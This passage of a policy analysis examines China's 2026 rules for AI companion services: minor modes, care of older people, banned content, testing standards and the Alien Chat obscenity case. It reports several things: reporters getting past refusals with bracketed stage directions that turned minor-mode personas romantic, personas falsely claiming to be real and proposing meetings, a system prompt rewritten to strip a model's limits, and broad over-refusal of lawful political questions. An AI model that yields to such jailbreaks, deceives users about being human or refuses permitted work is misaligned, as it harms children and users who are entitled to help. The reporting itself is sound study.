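Providers can also infer age from behaviour. One Maoxiang user got a warning that the user might be a minor after mentioning having grown to 170 centimetres this year. Beijing Daily's reporter got the same warning after claiming to be 13, but could close it and carry on. The draft required minor mode for suspected minors. Under the final text, a company can argue that it only suspected a user was a minor and had not "identified" one, which is reasonable after a remark about height but weak after a user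 has stated her age.

Inference will also misclassify adults. Zhang Shule proposed looking for accounts that are active mainly after school and in the holidays, a pattern that also fits most teachers. If a 24-year-old teacher complains to her AI persona about homework every evening, the app might switch her to minor mode. Article 14 gives her a channel for appeal, and Article 21 requires easy access, a clear procedure, a deadline for the reply and notice of the result. Neither article sets a maximum length for the deadline or specifies what proof is enough. She will most likely have to send her identity card, so age inference spares only correctly classified users a real-name check.

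A user who appeals being classified as a minor may lose her AI character before the appeal is decided. Minors who selected "under 18" told Beijing Daily that they could not reverse the choice and that characters they had long talked with disappeared from their profiles. A provider that expects appeals should hide such characters and keep their data until the appeal is over.

Checking age on the phone itself would avoid some of this. In late 2024 the CAC published guidelines that extended minor mode from apps to devices and app stores, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *记者实测* (2026). If a parent sets the whole phone to minor mode and apps follow that setting, a companion app doesn't need to collect anyone's identity number. The setting doesn't protect a child who borrows a parent's phone.

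### What the newspapers found

Reporters tested companion apps at least four times between April and August 2026. 张 (2026) carried out the widest of these tests for the Southern Metropolis Daily and reported it in *AI拟人化新规前夜*.

| Date in 2026 | Tested by | Apps | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April to early May | 林 and colleagues | EchoMe, Zhumengdao, Miaowu | Users could skip the youth mode with one tap |
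| Published 14 July | 张 | Ten, including Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao | No minor mode fully blocked intimate role-play |
| Published 16 July | Beijing Daily | Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao, EVE, MoMood and others | Stricter minor modes, but three leading apps let new users in without an identity check |
| August | The Beijing News | Eight, not named | Six had a warning that users could skip, two checked identity numbers, none checked faces |

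In the spring test by 林 and colleagues, one character said it was never too early for love, even in junior secondary school. EchoMe has since left the app stores, after the local regulator intervened. Zhumengdao has added an age check, and Miaowu has added identity checks. But when the reporters checked Miaowu again from 15 July, they still found a character described as a 16-year-old girl among sexualised personas, and a plot about dating one's younger sister.

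张 also tested how the apps behaved in minor mode. Only two of the ten apps had any way to verify age, and one let users start a romance without an account. PinkTalk's minor mode still offered 11 characters for romance, including a 38-year-old woman who liked to drink. A Maoxiang character agreed to be the father of the tester, who was posing as a child, and told the tester to confide only in him from then on. Two apps, 芋泥Neko and 幽光, refused to play a parent but immediately agreed to play an older brother or sister, who is also a relative.

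Several apps refused a request for a boyfriend because the user was too young or hardly knew the character. The tester then typed a bracketed stage direction saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The characters accepted this and continued as lovers, and no app later ended the story because the user had said she was a minor. The filters checked individual requests without accounting for the direction of the conversation.

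When the tester asked whether they were real and could meet, some characters kept pretending to be real and named a meeting place, such as a dance rehearsal room. When the tester expressed extreme distress, only Zhumengdao displayed a crisis line.

Zhumengdao also shows how a strict-looking mode can fail. Beijing Daily reported that its minor mode allowed 40 minutes of use a day, with a reminder every 15 minutes, and capped payments at 50 yuan each and 200 yuan a month. Children from 9 to 15 could use only a few personas, including a farming simulator and a "praise simulator". Two days before that report, the Southern Metropolis Daily published its conversation with the praise simulator in minor mode. After some hesitation, the simulator agreed to be the tester's partner, told the tester to announce this to everyone the next day, and demanded that the tester swear never to like anyone else.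 The age band is also odd because it groups 13-year-olds, who need a guardian's consent, with 15-year-olds, who do not.

Maoxiang took the opposite approach. Just Security, citing Beijing Daily, wrote that its minor mode left four personas: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a guide to classical Chinese. But Beijing Daily's report of 16 July said that although the teaching personas appeared on the home page, when the reporter tried to open a chat, the app showed a message that the function was unavailable in minor mode. In August the Beijing News described an unnamed app whose minor mode offered conversations on the same four subjects. If that was Maoxiang, the company had apparently restored the teaching personas.

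The August test matters most because the rules were in force by then. In the minor mode of one popular app, the reporter made romantic advances to a character in a story about a young inventor. The character acted reluctant at first, then played along and called the reporter "husband". In eleven exchanges with her, the reporter also received three offers that cost virtual money, one of them worth about 3.50 yuan.

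Reporters who try to get bad responses from an app can't establish how often ordinary children get them, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. But the inventor story is harder to excuse than Zhou Qi's borrowed identities. A provider may not know that a girl is using her father's number, whereas in minor mode it has already classified the user as a child and is responsible for what its characters say.

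It is technically possible for AI characters to refuse minors' requests for intimacy. The 21st Century Business Herald's *手游未保测评* (2026) tested the AI characters in two large mobile games in June and judged that both dealt reasonably with such requests and with extreme distress. Refusing is easier for a game, whose players come for combat, than for a companion app, which has to deny minors the intimacy it sells to other users.

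### Evidence from the limits on video games

China has used real-name registration to enforce age limits before. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days, and in 2021 it allowed them only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Children got round these limits by using adults' identity numbers.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play had become rarer after the 2019 limits. Their data covered players of all ages, so the total could hide a fall among minors. The study does not cover the much stricter limits of 2021.

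The number of apps that have a minor mode may be a poor measure of how well Article 14 works. Zhang Shule called real-name checks a fence put up after the sheep had gone, which will slow children down but which some will get past. The checks still help, because a mildly curious 12-year-old may give up at the first form. Children who already have an AI companion and miss it are the most likely to get past them.

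### Whether a flat ban is right

The case for the ban is that teenagers are still learning to get on with people. Zhang Linghan, quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), argued that emotional dependence on these services weakens the ability to settle conflicts and build deep relationships. An AI partner that always gives way is poor preparation for a first romantic relationship. The Reporter for Kids' *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions* says the brain regions for social reasoning are especially open to change during adolescence. It cites an American survey of 1,060 teenagers in which one in five spent at least as much time with an AI companion as with real friends. In China, a survey of more than 8,500 minors found that a similar share preferred to chat only with AI.

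This evidence suggests that the children most attached to a virtual partner are often those with the least practice at real friendship. It doesn't prove that AI companions cause isolation, since lonely teenagers have more reason to seek them out.

Younger children can lose interest in other people too. A mother told the Zhoushan Evening News that after three months with an AI companion, her four-year-old no longer wanted to go to kindergarten because the AI was much more fun than the other children. The mother deleted the app. Her account is an argument for requiring parental consent for children under 14, since a parent can then see what is happening and act. It also raises doubts about Article 6, which encourages companies to expand into childcare.

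The main objection is that isolated teenagers will lose a source of support they use. Zhou Qi said she could hardly find a friend or partner in real life whose thinking matched hers so well. Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7 percent of those who did found it helpful, according to a study cited by Just Security. That figure doesn't show whether their mental health improved. Teenagers can also get advice without a virtual boyfriend, since Article 14 still lets them confide in a persona that is neither a lover nor a relative.

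The objection applies more strongly to what companies have done. EVE now admits only adults, and in July Maoxiang's minor mode had no characters to talk to. An empty minor mode is the safest legal choice for a company, but it gives a lonely 15-year-old a strong reason to borrow her mother's identity card. The adult account has no spending limits and sends no alerts to her parents. If she writes that she wants to die, the provider will think an adult wrote it.

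Chinese teenagers who are shut out of mainstream services could move to less safe ones, although Article 25 requires app stores to check the apps they list. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reported that as the most popular platforms outside China became stricter, banned users moved to small sites with weak age checks, where developers could read their private chats.

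The ban on virtual partners is nevertheless justified. Teenagers report benefiting from having someone who listens, and a persona can provide that without declaring love. The ban on virtual relatives is harder to defend in every case, especially when a parent wants to leave a child a familiar voice. The Measures give providers no incentive to offer teenagers a decent alternative, such as a supervised persona that remembers a bad week at school, refuses romance even when the user prompts it with a stage direction in brackets, and brings in an adult when necessary.

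The Measures also have no rule for ending existing relationships. 程 reports a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a companion, then found its romantic side restricted without notice and no customer service to ask. Article 20 requires notice when a provider stops a service, but does not cover a child whose persona vanishes because the provider has learned her age. At very little cost, a company could give her a week's warning, a copy of the chats and a last conversation that points her to a person she can talk to.

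## Companionship for older people

The Measures both encourage and restrict AI companionship for older people, an approach that 段, 王 and colleagues describe as "encouragement plus restraint". Article 6 encourages providers to expand "in an orderly way" into cultural communication, childcare, companionship for older people and support for people with special needs. This encouragement comes with no money or exemptions. Companies that make AI companions for older people have the same general duties as other AI companion companies, plus those in Article 15.

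China's aging population gives the state a reason to want such products. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) puts the population aged 60 and above at more than 323 million at the end of 2025, about 23 percent of the total. According to Just Security, more than half of them are "empty-nest" elderly, whose children don't live with them, though many still live with a spouse. In *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, Chen (2026) expects this age group to pass 400 million by 2035 and cites a forecast that China will be short of more than five million care workers within five years.

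Article 15 requires providers that serve older people to guide them in healthy use, warn them prominently of safety risks, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help with the service, and protect their legal rights. A smart speaker without a screen would have to give its warnings aloud. The article doesn't require a special mode like the one for minors. It also doesn't set an age at which these duties begin, but China's law on the rights of older people applies from age 60.

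The duty to help covers only help with using the service, such as finding the volume control. A woman who tells her speaker that she has fallen and can't get up would have to rely on the crisis duties in Article 13 instead.

### AI relatives

The draft contained a ban that the final text dropped. The table compares the CAC's draft with the final rules in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation.

| | Draft | Final text |
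|---|---|---|
| Encouraged uses | Cultural communication, companionship for older people | The same, plus childcare and support for people with special needs |
| Condition for expanding | Full demonstration of safety and reliability | "Orderly" expansion |
| Guidance on healthy use and risk warnings for older users | Not mentioned | Required |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | Not banned |
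| Imitating "specific related persons" of an older user | Banned, without a definition | Not banned |

The draft would have let a ten-year-old have a virtual grandmother with a guardian's consent, but barred a 70-year-old, even one in perfect health, from having a virtual sister. The final Measures allow the 70-year-old's virtual sister but not the child's virtual grandmother.

No official explanation for the change is known. Legal Affairs Reference reports remarks by a CAC official, but they concern general aims, such as the sound development of these services.

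Preventing fraud is one argument for the ban. A mother who talks to a digital copy of her son every evening gets used to trusting an artificial version of his voice, and may be slower to doubt a stranger who calls with the same voice and asks for money. NPR (2024) reported that two Chinese makers of digital copies, Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence, had responded to scams that used faked voices and faces by requiring permission from the person copied. If that person was dead, they required the family's permission and proof of kinship. But the ban would have applied to providers of companion services, and would probably not have deterred criminals who clone voices to steal savings.

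The stronger argument is that an older person may mistake a simulated relative for the real one. A man in Shandong province died in a road accident in 2025, and his family hid it from his mother, who is in her 80s and, according to NDTV, has heart disease. They hired Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain, to impersonate the son on video calls. According to CGTN (2026), Zhang filmed himself performing the call and then laid the son's face and voice over his own. Alice Yan of the South China Morning Post reported that the calls were regular. Speaking to AFP about a case of this kind, Zhang called such a creation a "well-intentioned lie" and said that the firm always works with the family's consent, according to The Vibes.

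Even without the ban, the final text rules out pretending to the mother that the AI is her son. Article 18 requires the AI notice to go to the user, and she is the user, so her family's consent isn't enough. If a human performer speaks every line and AI supplies only the son's appearance, the service may fall outside the Measures, because AI isn't producing his side of the conversation. The older rules on deep synthesis would still apply.

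The final text does allow an AI relative that the user knows to be artificial. An older man who knows that his wife is dead, for example, can decide for himself whether to listen to an AI version of her voice. Some people value such personas. When the big chatbot services closed theirs in July, Just Security found users who had spent years training copies of dead relatives and partners and were mourning their loss.

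A notice that a persona is AI protects only people who can understand and remember it. A woman with dementia may read that the persona of her late husband is AI and believe ten minutes later that she is talking to him. Repeating the notice could make things worse if she learns of his death anew each time. The draft would have protected her by denying the service to everyone her age, including healthy people, and Article 15 offers her little beyond guidance.

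董 and 汪 propose something between the two. Before a user opens a custom companion or a highly immersive role-play, the provider would assess the user's understanding and level of risk, for example with a standard questionnaire. The result could limit functions or trigger extra protection, but would not normally bar anyone from the service. A user with an intellectual disability or a mental health problem would name a contact, who would have to agree before the user received emotional companionship. For an AI relative, the most useful question would be whether the user understands that they are not talking to the real person. Regulators were right to drop the flat ban, because age is a poor guide to whether someone can understand this, but they have put nothing in its place for people who can't.

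### What older people actually use

Much of the technology that Chinese officials and newspapers present as AI for older people offers no companionship. In Luyang District of Hefei, a government-funded programme has put door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. If a door doesn't move for 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert, and relatives, community workers and officials share the follow-up. There are about a dozen alerts a day, according to Xinhua. Elsewhere in the city, a robot at a community centre analyses faces and small body movements to report on a person's mental state. The Measures don't cover either system because neither provides companionship.

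Voice assistants come a little closer to companionship. China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026) describes Zhang Weirong, 76, who orders meals from community canteens by speaking to a device on his desk. Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher in Changchun with the smart speaker, also uses an assistant on her phone. She asks it practical questions, such as whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes and why her clivia's leaves are turning yellow. But in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, she also says she feels more at ease with the speaker around, since her children can't always be there.

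Some care homes use robots to entertain residents. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a visit to a nursing home in Shenzhen where one robot recited a well-known modern poem while residents quietly followed along, another led tai chi and a third played Chinese chess. At a home in Wuzhen, the most useful machine for companionship may be a mobile shower system. The home's director told Chen that bathing a bedridden resident used to take two carers and now takes one, which leaves staff more time to talk with residents.

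Many older people use general chatbots for conversation. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou between March and May 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them (39 percent) had used AI for company, to share their day, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. Of these, 84 percent used Doubao and 34 percent used DeepSeek (some used both), and about a quarter needed someone's help to operate the app. The sample came from six health centres and their neighbourhoods, so the 39 percent figure can't be generalised to all older people.

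Article 15, which gives older people special protection, binds only providers of human-like interactive services. One of the least settled questions under Article 2 is whether a general chatbot becomes such a service when someone confides in it every night. The protection may therefore not cover general chatbots, the products in which older people most often seek company.

### Whether it makes people less lonely

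Using AI for company appeared to reduce loneliness in the Guangzhou survey. Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with three questions that give a score from 3 to 9. Among people with an average number of friends and relatives to turn to, those who used AI for company scored about 1.2 points lower than those who did not, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points for people with few human contacts and 0.7 for people with many.

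A survey taken at a single point in time can't establish that the chatbot caused the difference. People who were less lonely to begin with may have been more willing to try one. The users were also better educated and more confident with phones. The researchers adjusted for both, but they had no measure of how lonely anyone had been before.

A randomised trial deals with that problem. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo, with an average age of 82, and gave about half of them a small talking robot for four weeks. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other group. The difference of 3.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half of the 7 points the researchers had assumed would be meaningful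 when they planned the trial.

A larger limitation is that human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's answers to what people told it. Relatives could also type messages for it to read aloud. The trial is good evidence that lonely people benefit when a person answers them through a friendly machine, but much weaker evidence about a language model that answers alone.

Reviews that pool studies differ on whether social robots and conversational agents reduce loneliness. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found that social robots reduced loneliness, with larger effects in care institutions than in private homes. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, of which there were eight with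 611 participants. It found a small reduction in depression but no significant effect on loneliness.

The second result leaves open whether the products work. Only three of the eight trials measured loneliness, and they differed so much that the pooled estimate is compatible with a very large benefit or with considerable harm. The first review has more data, but it included studies without a control group, in which people might have become less lonely anyway. Many of the robots it covered were also shaped like pets and have little in common with a chatbot.

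There is less research on smart speakers. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study that followed 291 older people living alone and found that loneliness had improved after two months among those who often used an AI speaker. Trials from mainland China are even scarcer. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* summarises one non-randomised comparison of ChatGPT with mindfulness training, in which four people completed the ChatGPT course and eight completed the mindfulness course. Participants said ChatGPT felt robotic.

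These studies suggest that AI companionship probably brings some short-term relief from loneliness, especially for people who see few others. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026), a later analysis of the Tokyo trial, found that loneliness fell more among robot users who had had less social contact beforehand, which is consistent with the Guangzhou findings. AI companionship is not yet an established remedy, and the government encouraged it before anyone had run a decent trial of it in China.

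### A widow and her speaker

If a companion relieves loneliness, people will want to use it every day and will miss it when it is gone. Both are also signs of dependence. Suppose a 78-year-old widow talks for three hours a day to a speaker that remembers her husband's name and asks how she slept, so the Measures apply.

Article 8(5) prohibits excessive catering to users that induces dependence and harms their real relationships, so three hours of conversation between an older woman and a companion speaker is not in itself a breach. If she still has lunch with her daughter on Sundays and goes to choir practice, the company has probably done nothing wrong. It is likely in breach if the speaker agrees with all her complaints about her daughter and tells her that it, at least, is always there, and she stops answering her daughter's calls. The two-hour reminder in Article 18 depends only on the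 length of use, so it applies equally in both cases.

The Guangzhou survey supports considering more than the time people spend using AI. Chen and colleagues asked the 168 users whether they relied on AI to calm down, felt unsettled when the app was unavailable, found it hard to stop using it and struggled to manage their feelings without it. Each additional point on this five-point dependence scale was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness, while frequency of use had no clear association with loneliness. A rough calculation combining two separate analyses suggests that a user about 1.6 points above the average for dependence would be as lonely as a similar person who didn't use AI for company. The survey can't show whether dependence or loneliness came first, since very lonely people may become more dependent on AI.

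Feeling unsettled when the speaker breaks is the least worrying of the four signs, because the widow would feel much the same if her sister stopped phoning on Thursdays. There is more reason for concern if she can't stop using the speaker, or can't get through a bad afternoon without it.

A widow with hardly any contacts has the most to gain from the speaker, but Article 8(5) protects her least because she has few relationships to harm. Article 10's ban on aiming to replace social contact and the guidance that Article 15 requires matter more for her. The speaker could give that guidance in conversation by suggesting that she ring her daughter or, like the robot in Tokyo, by passing on her daughter's messages. Some participants in the Tokyo trial reported more contact with other people, although the trial found no significant change in how often they met or phoned friends and family.

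None of these studies seems to cover what happens after the companion is taken away. In the Tokyo trial, staff handed out the final questionnaire when they collected the robot, so the results can't show whether the loneliness returned afterwards. Article 20 requires a provider to announce in advance that it is ending a service, but sets no notice period. For a woman of 78 who can't read small print on a phone, a decent provider would have the speaker tell her several times over some weeks, and would also tell her daughter.

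## Banned political and public-order content

Article 8(1) lists content that a human-like interactive service may not generate for users of any age. Most of the list repeats Article 4 of the 2023 rules on generative AI, which still apply to companion apps. The table compares the two lists, using シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the Measures and the Chinese text of the 2023 rules.

| Subject | 2023 rules, Article 4 | Measures, Article 8(1) |
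|---|---|---|
| The state | Endangering national security and interests, harming the national image | Endangering national security, honour and interests |
| Subversion | Inciting subversion of state power or overthrow of the socialist system | The same |
| Separatism | Inciting separatism, undermining national unity and social stability | The same, without "social stability" |
| Extremism and history | Promoting terrorism or extremism | The same, plus "historical nihilism" |
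| Core socialist values | A duty to uphold them | A ban on content contrary to them |
| Religion | No ban, only a duty to prevent discrimination by belief | Illegal religious activities |
| Social groups | Ethnic hatred and discrimination | The same, plus stirring up antagonism between groups |
| Vice and crime | Violence, obscenity and pornography | The same, plus gambling and incitement to crime |
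| Falsehood | False and harmful information | Rumours |
| Other people | Infringing their reputation, honour, likeness or privacy | Insult, defamation and other infringements of their rights |

### What the Measures add

"Historical nihilism" is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undercut its own, for example by belittling revolutionary heroes. The Measures don't define it. An AI companion could come close to it in an ordinary conversation. If an 80-year-old woman talks about losing a brother in the famine around 1960, the companion can say how terrible that must have been without promoting any view of history. If it adds that he starved because of the party's policies, a regulator might well call that historical nihilism, although many historians outside China would agree with the companion.

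The core socialist values are twelve official ideals, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and integrity. The 2023 rules require providers to uphold them, while Article 8(1) bans content that goes against them. The ban is slightly easier to satisfy because neutral content, such as a persona's remarks about the rain, doesn't violate it. But the values are so general that they give a company little guidance on which sentences to block.

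The ban on stirring up antagonism between groups may matter more to companion apps than the bans on subversion. For example, a persona comforting a woman after a break-up might tell her that all men are parasites. A single remark like this hardly threatens public order, but a character that repeats it every night to thousands of users is a more plausible target. Illegal religious activity is harder to picture in a chat, though a priest persona that hears confessions might qualify, depending on China's separate rules on religion online.

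The additions on vice and crime are easier to apply. A persona may explain the rules of poker but may not steer a user to a betting site, and a jealous character may not urge a user to smash her ex-boyfriend's car. The ban on "rumours" includes harmless ones, whereas the 2023 rules ban false information only if it is harmful. But the ban can't sensibly cover a persona's fictional claim to have just come back from Chengdu, because it gives the user no false information about the real world.

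The two lists also end differently. The 2023 list ends with a reference to content "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a company can argue that each item covers only what some other law already forbids. Article 8(1) has no such wording and ends with "and the like", which on paper makes the new ban broader even where the items are identical.

### Training data

Article 11 regulates the data that providers use to train and fine-tune models. The 2023 rules already required lawful sources and measures to improve accuracy and diversity. Article 11 adds that the data must conform to core socialist values, and that providers must clean and label it, guard against tampering and inspect it routinely.

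It also names two training methods. In negative sampling, developers show the model examples of bad answers so that it learns to avoid them. In adversarial training, testers try to provoke banned answers, and developers train the model on its failures. Both methods need examples of the content that the data is supposed to exclude. Developers can solve this in practice by keeping such examples apart from ordinary training text and labeling them as what the model must not write.

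Providers must also assess the safety of synthetic data, which is data produced by another model, when they use it for training. For example, a company that makes AI companions might use a large model to write 50,000 romantic dialogues that teach a smaller model its tone. If the large model is foreign, the smaller one could also learn to answer questions about Taiwan the way the large one does.

### How companies test for banned content

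Neither set of rules contains a pass mark. Singer and Sheehan recount that the pass marks for the 2023 rules first came from a document by the standards committee TC260. The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April 2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), which replaces its earlier translation of a 2024 draft. A separate standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, also took effect on 1 November 2025.

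MiniMax, the maker of Xingye, helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, and the law professor Zhang Linghan was one of the main drafters. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports the registration of AI services, so companies have good reason to follow it. It lists 31 risks and sets these minimum figures:

| What the company checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
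| Training data after filtering | At least 96% clean in a manual sample of 4,000 items, and 98% in an automated sample of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Questions that test for risky output | A bank of 2,000, updated monthly; at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of 500; at least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
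| Questions the model must not refuse | A bank of 500; at most 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. This is stricter than allowing the same rate in ordinary use, because the questions are meant to provoke such answers and the threshold applies to the model's output before filtering. The company must also screen what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content.

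The last row of the table limits censorship. A model must answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything about politics. But the standard lets the company exempt a specialised model from answering questions on subjects outside its field, as long as the company adds those subjects to the ones the model must refuse. A company that persuaded the regulator that romance was a specialised field could therefore have its personas refuse to discuss history.

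The standard's risk list follows the 2023 rules, so it doesn't name historical nihilism, illegal religious activity, group antagonism or gambling. At best, these fall under its item for other content that the law prohibits. By February 2026, TC260 had invited proposals for a standard to accompany the Measures, according to Singer and Sheehan. Such a standard could add the missing subjects. It would also need a different kind of test, because the current one samples separate questions and has no step for personas or long conversations.

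### When a persona is speaking

A general chatbot can report that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who lost the civil war in 1949, regarded the Communists as bandits. A chatbot playing Chiang says so in the first person, as the character's sincere belief. Article 8(1) has no exception for fiction or history, but the wording of some bans leaves room for such a persona. The bans on subversion and separatism cover "inciting", and those on extremism and historical nihilism cover "promoting". A Chiang persona that talks about his campaigns of the 1930s does neither, but one that tells the user what should happen to the present government comes much closer to violating these bans.

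The ban on content contrary to core socialist values has no such verb. Read literally, it would cover any convincing villain. Regulators are unlikely to want that, since Chinese television has many villains, such as Japanese officers and corrupt landlords, who express appalling values. Presumably it matters whether the story as a whole endorses the character, but a filter that checks one line at a time can't detect this.

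Companies may avoid giving characters political opinions of their own, even though Article 8(1) does not ban criticism of a policy. For example, the maker of a persona modelled on a grumpy taxi driver may prefer that he talk only about football, rather than complain about house prices and the local bus company. The company has little to gain from the complaints and no clear rule about when they become an attack on the country's honour.

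The privacy of the chat offers little protection, because the ban covers generating content, whether or not anyone else reads it. If a user calls her boss a thief and her persona agrees, the persona has arguably produced a defamatory statement, though a sensible regulator would not pursue it, because no third person has heard the accusation and the boss's reputation is intact.

Users often steer the conversation into banned content themselves. For example, someone might spend three weeks plotting a revolt in an imaginary kingdom, then give the king a real politician's name. Article 8 applies only to the provider, but Article 4 of the 2023 rules also applies to people who use generative AI, so this user could still be breaking a rule. The provider is also responsible, because Article 9 of the 2023 rules gives it the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. If the provider finds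 that someone is using the service for illegal activity, Article 14 of those rules requires it to act against the user, for example by warning him or restricting his account, and to report the matter to the authorities.

A developer at a large internet company described three layers of defence to the magazine China Newsweek. The model learns limits in training, the company's standing instructions take priority over the user's, and separate software analyses the user's intent and scans for certain words. Some users still get past these defences. The revolt would test all three layers because each message differs only slightly from the one before. The stage directions that turned personas in minor mode into lovers exploited the same weakness.

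Even a low failure rate can produce many banned replies on a popular app. Maoxiang had about 257,000 users a day in the May 2026 ranking. If each received 100 replies and one reply in 100,000 contained banned content, the app would produce about 257 banned replies a day. Both rates are assumptions, but the calculation shows why a company would rather block whole subjects than judge each reply.

### The Alien Chat case

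Li Di, who heads the AI company Nextie, told China Newsweek that the dividing line is between guarding against users who lead a model astray and building a product that leads users into vulgar talk. He said that computing costs for most companion products are ten times the revenue they can expect, and that some risk offering adult conversation to win paying customers. A Shanghai criminal case concerned an app built to lead users into vulgar talk.

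Alien Chat offered young people intimate company and emotional support. The Yangtse Evening Post reports that, according to the first judgment, the defendants began developing the app in May 2023 and released it in June. They connected it to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to overcome the model's moral limits. China Newsweek quotes the court as saying the prompt allowed intense violence and explicit sex, including fetishes, nudity and graphic imagery. The app drew in more users by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators.

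The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom some 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Police experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 segments, or 29 percent, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample excluded the roughly 92,000 people who never paid, but it makes it hard to argue that the obscene content came from a few users misusing a harmless app.

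Police arrested the two defendants in April 2024 after a user's report, and the app shut down. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them of making obscene materials for profit and sentenced them to four years and one and a half years in prison. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held a first hearing on 14 January 2026 but adjourned it, partly to consider whether experts should explain the technology. It held a second hearing on 21 May.

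The court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. The Beijing News learned from the defendants' family that the court had changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene materials for profit but left the sentences unchanged. Adding dissemination did not call for longer terms, because the same article of China's Criminal Law covers both acts and sets the same penalties for them.

The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police detained one defendant for making obscene materials, prosecutors charged him with disseminating them, and the trial court convicted him of making them. The underlying question was who produces an obscene reply when a user asks for it, a foreign company's model writes it and a Chinese app delivers it. To answer it, the trial court relied heavily on the system prompt, which the defendants had used to make a steady supply of such replies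 possible. Neither newspaper reports why the appeal court added dissemination, a term that fits poorly when a reply is sent only to the person who requested it.

The conduct ended more than two years before the Measures took effect, so Article 8(1) did not apply. The case shows that a company's managers face prison under criminal law for sexual content, not just a regulator's fine. The risk is lower for a company whose instructions forbid such content but whose users occasionally get round them. Much of the market falls between these two cases, with scantily dressed characters and tags such as "dominant", which Li Di considers a grey area. After the first verdict, legal experts called for clearer safety protocols for AI providers, according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026).

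### Official reasons and the risk of over-blocking

The CAC official quoted by Jiang named national security and the public interest among the aims of the Measures. Jiang's report doesn't give a separate reason for putting political bans into rules about companionship. One possible reason is that people may believe a trusted companion more readily than a search engine, so a persona that recruits for a terrorist group would be dangerous. That reasoning supports the bans on terrorism and incitement to crime, but it gives much weaker support to the bans concerning national honour and historical nihilism.

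The main objection is that broad terms lead companies to block lawful speech. Menglin Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that companies risk penalties if they leave banned content available, so refusing broadly is safer for them than refusing carefully. The 5 percent limit on wrongful refusals discourages this, but it covers only questions in the company's own test bank.

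Regulators have also pressed for stronger filters. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the CAC's report on a campaign from April to July 2025, in which companies improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Li Di expects companies to overcorrect at first and then settle on reasonable limits. He prefers this to the earlier lack of limits.

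Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so general caution or weak technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the four Chinese models, was also the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but one model is weak evidence, and only DeepSeek among the four dates from 2025.

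Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and made versions about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place by changing only the place names and the word for the government. Some requests involved organising other people, and others involved only expressing an opinion.

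| Share of requests refused, in English | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help with organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Opinion only | 32.6% | 0.5% |

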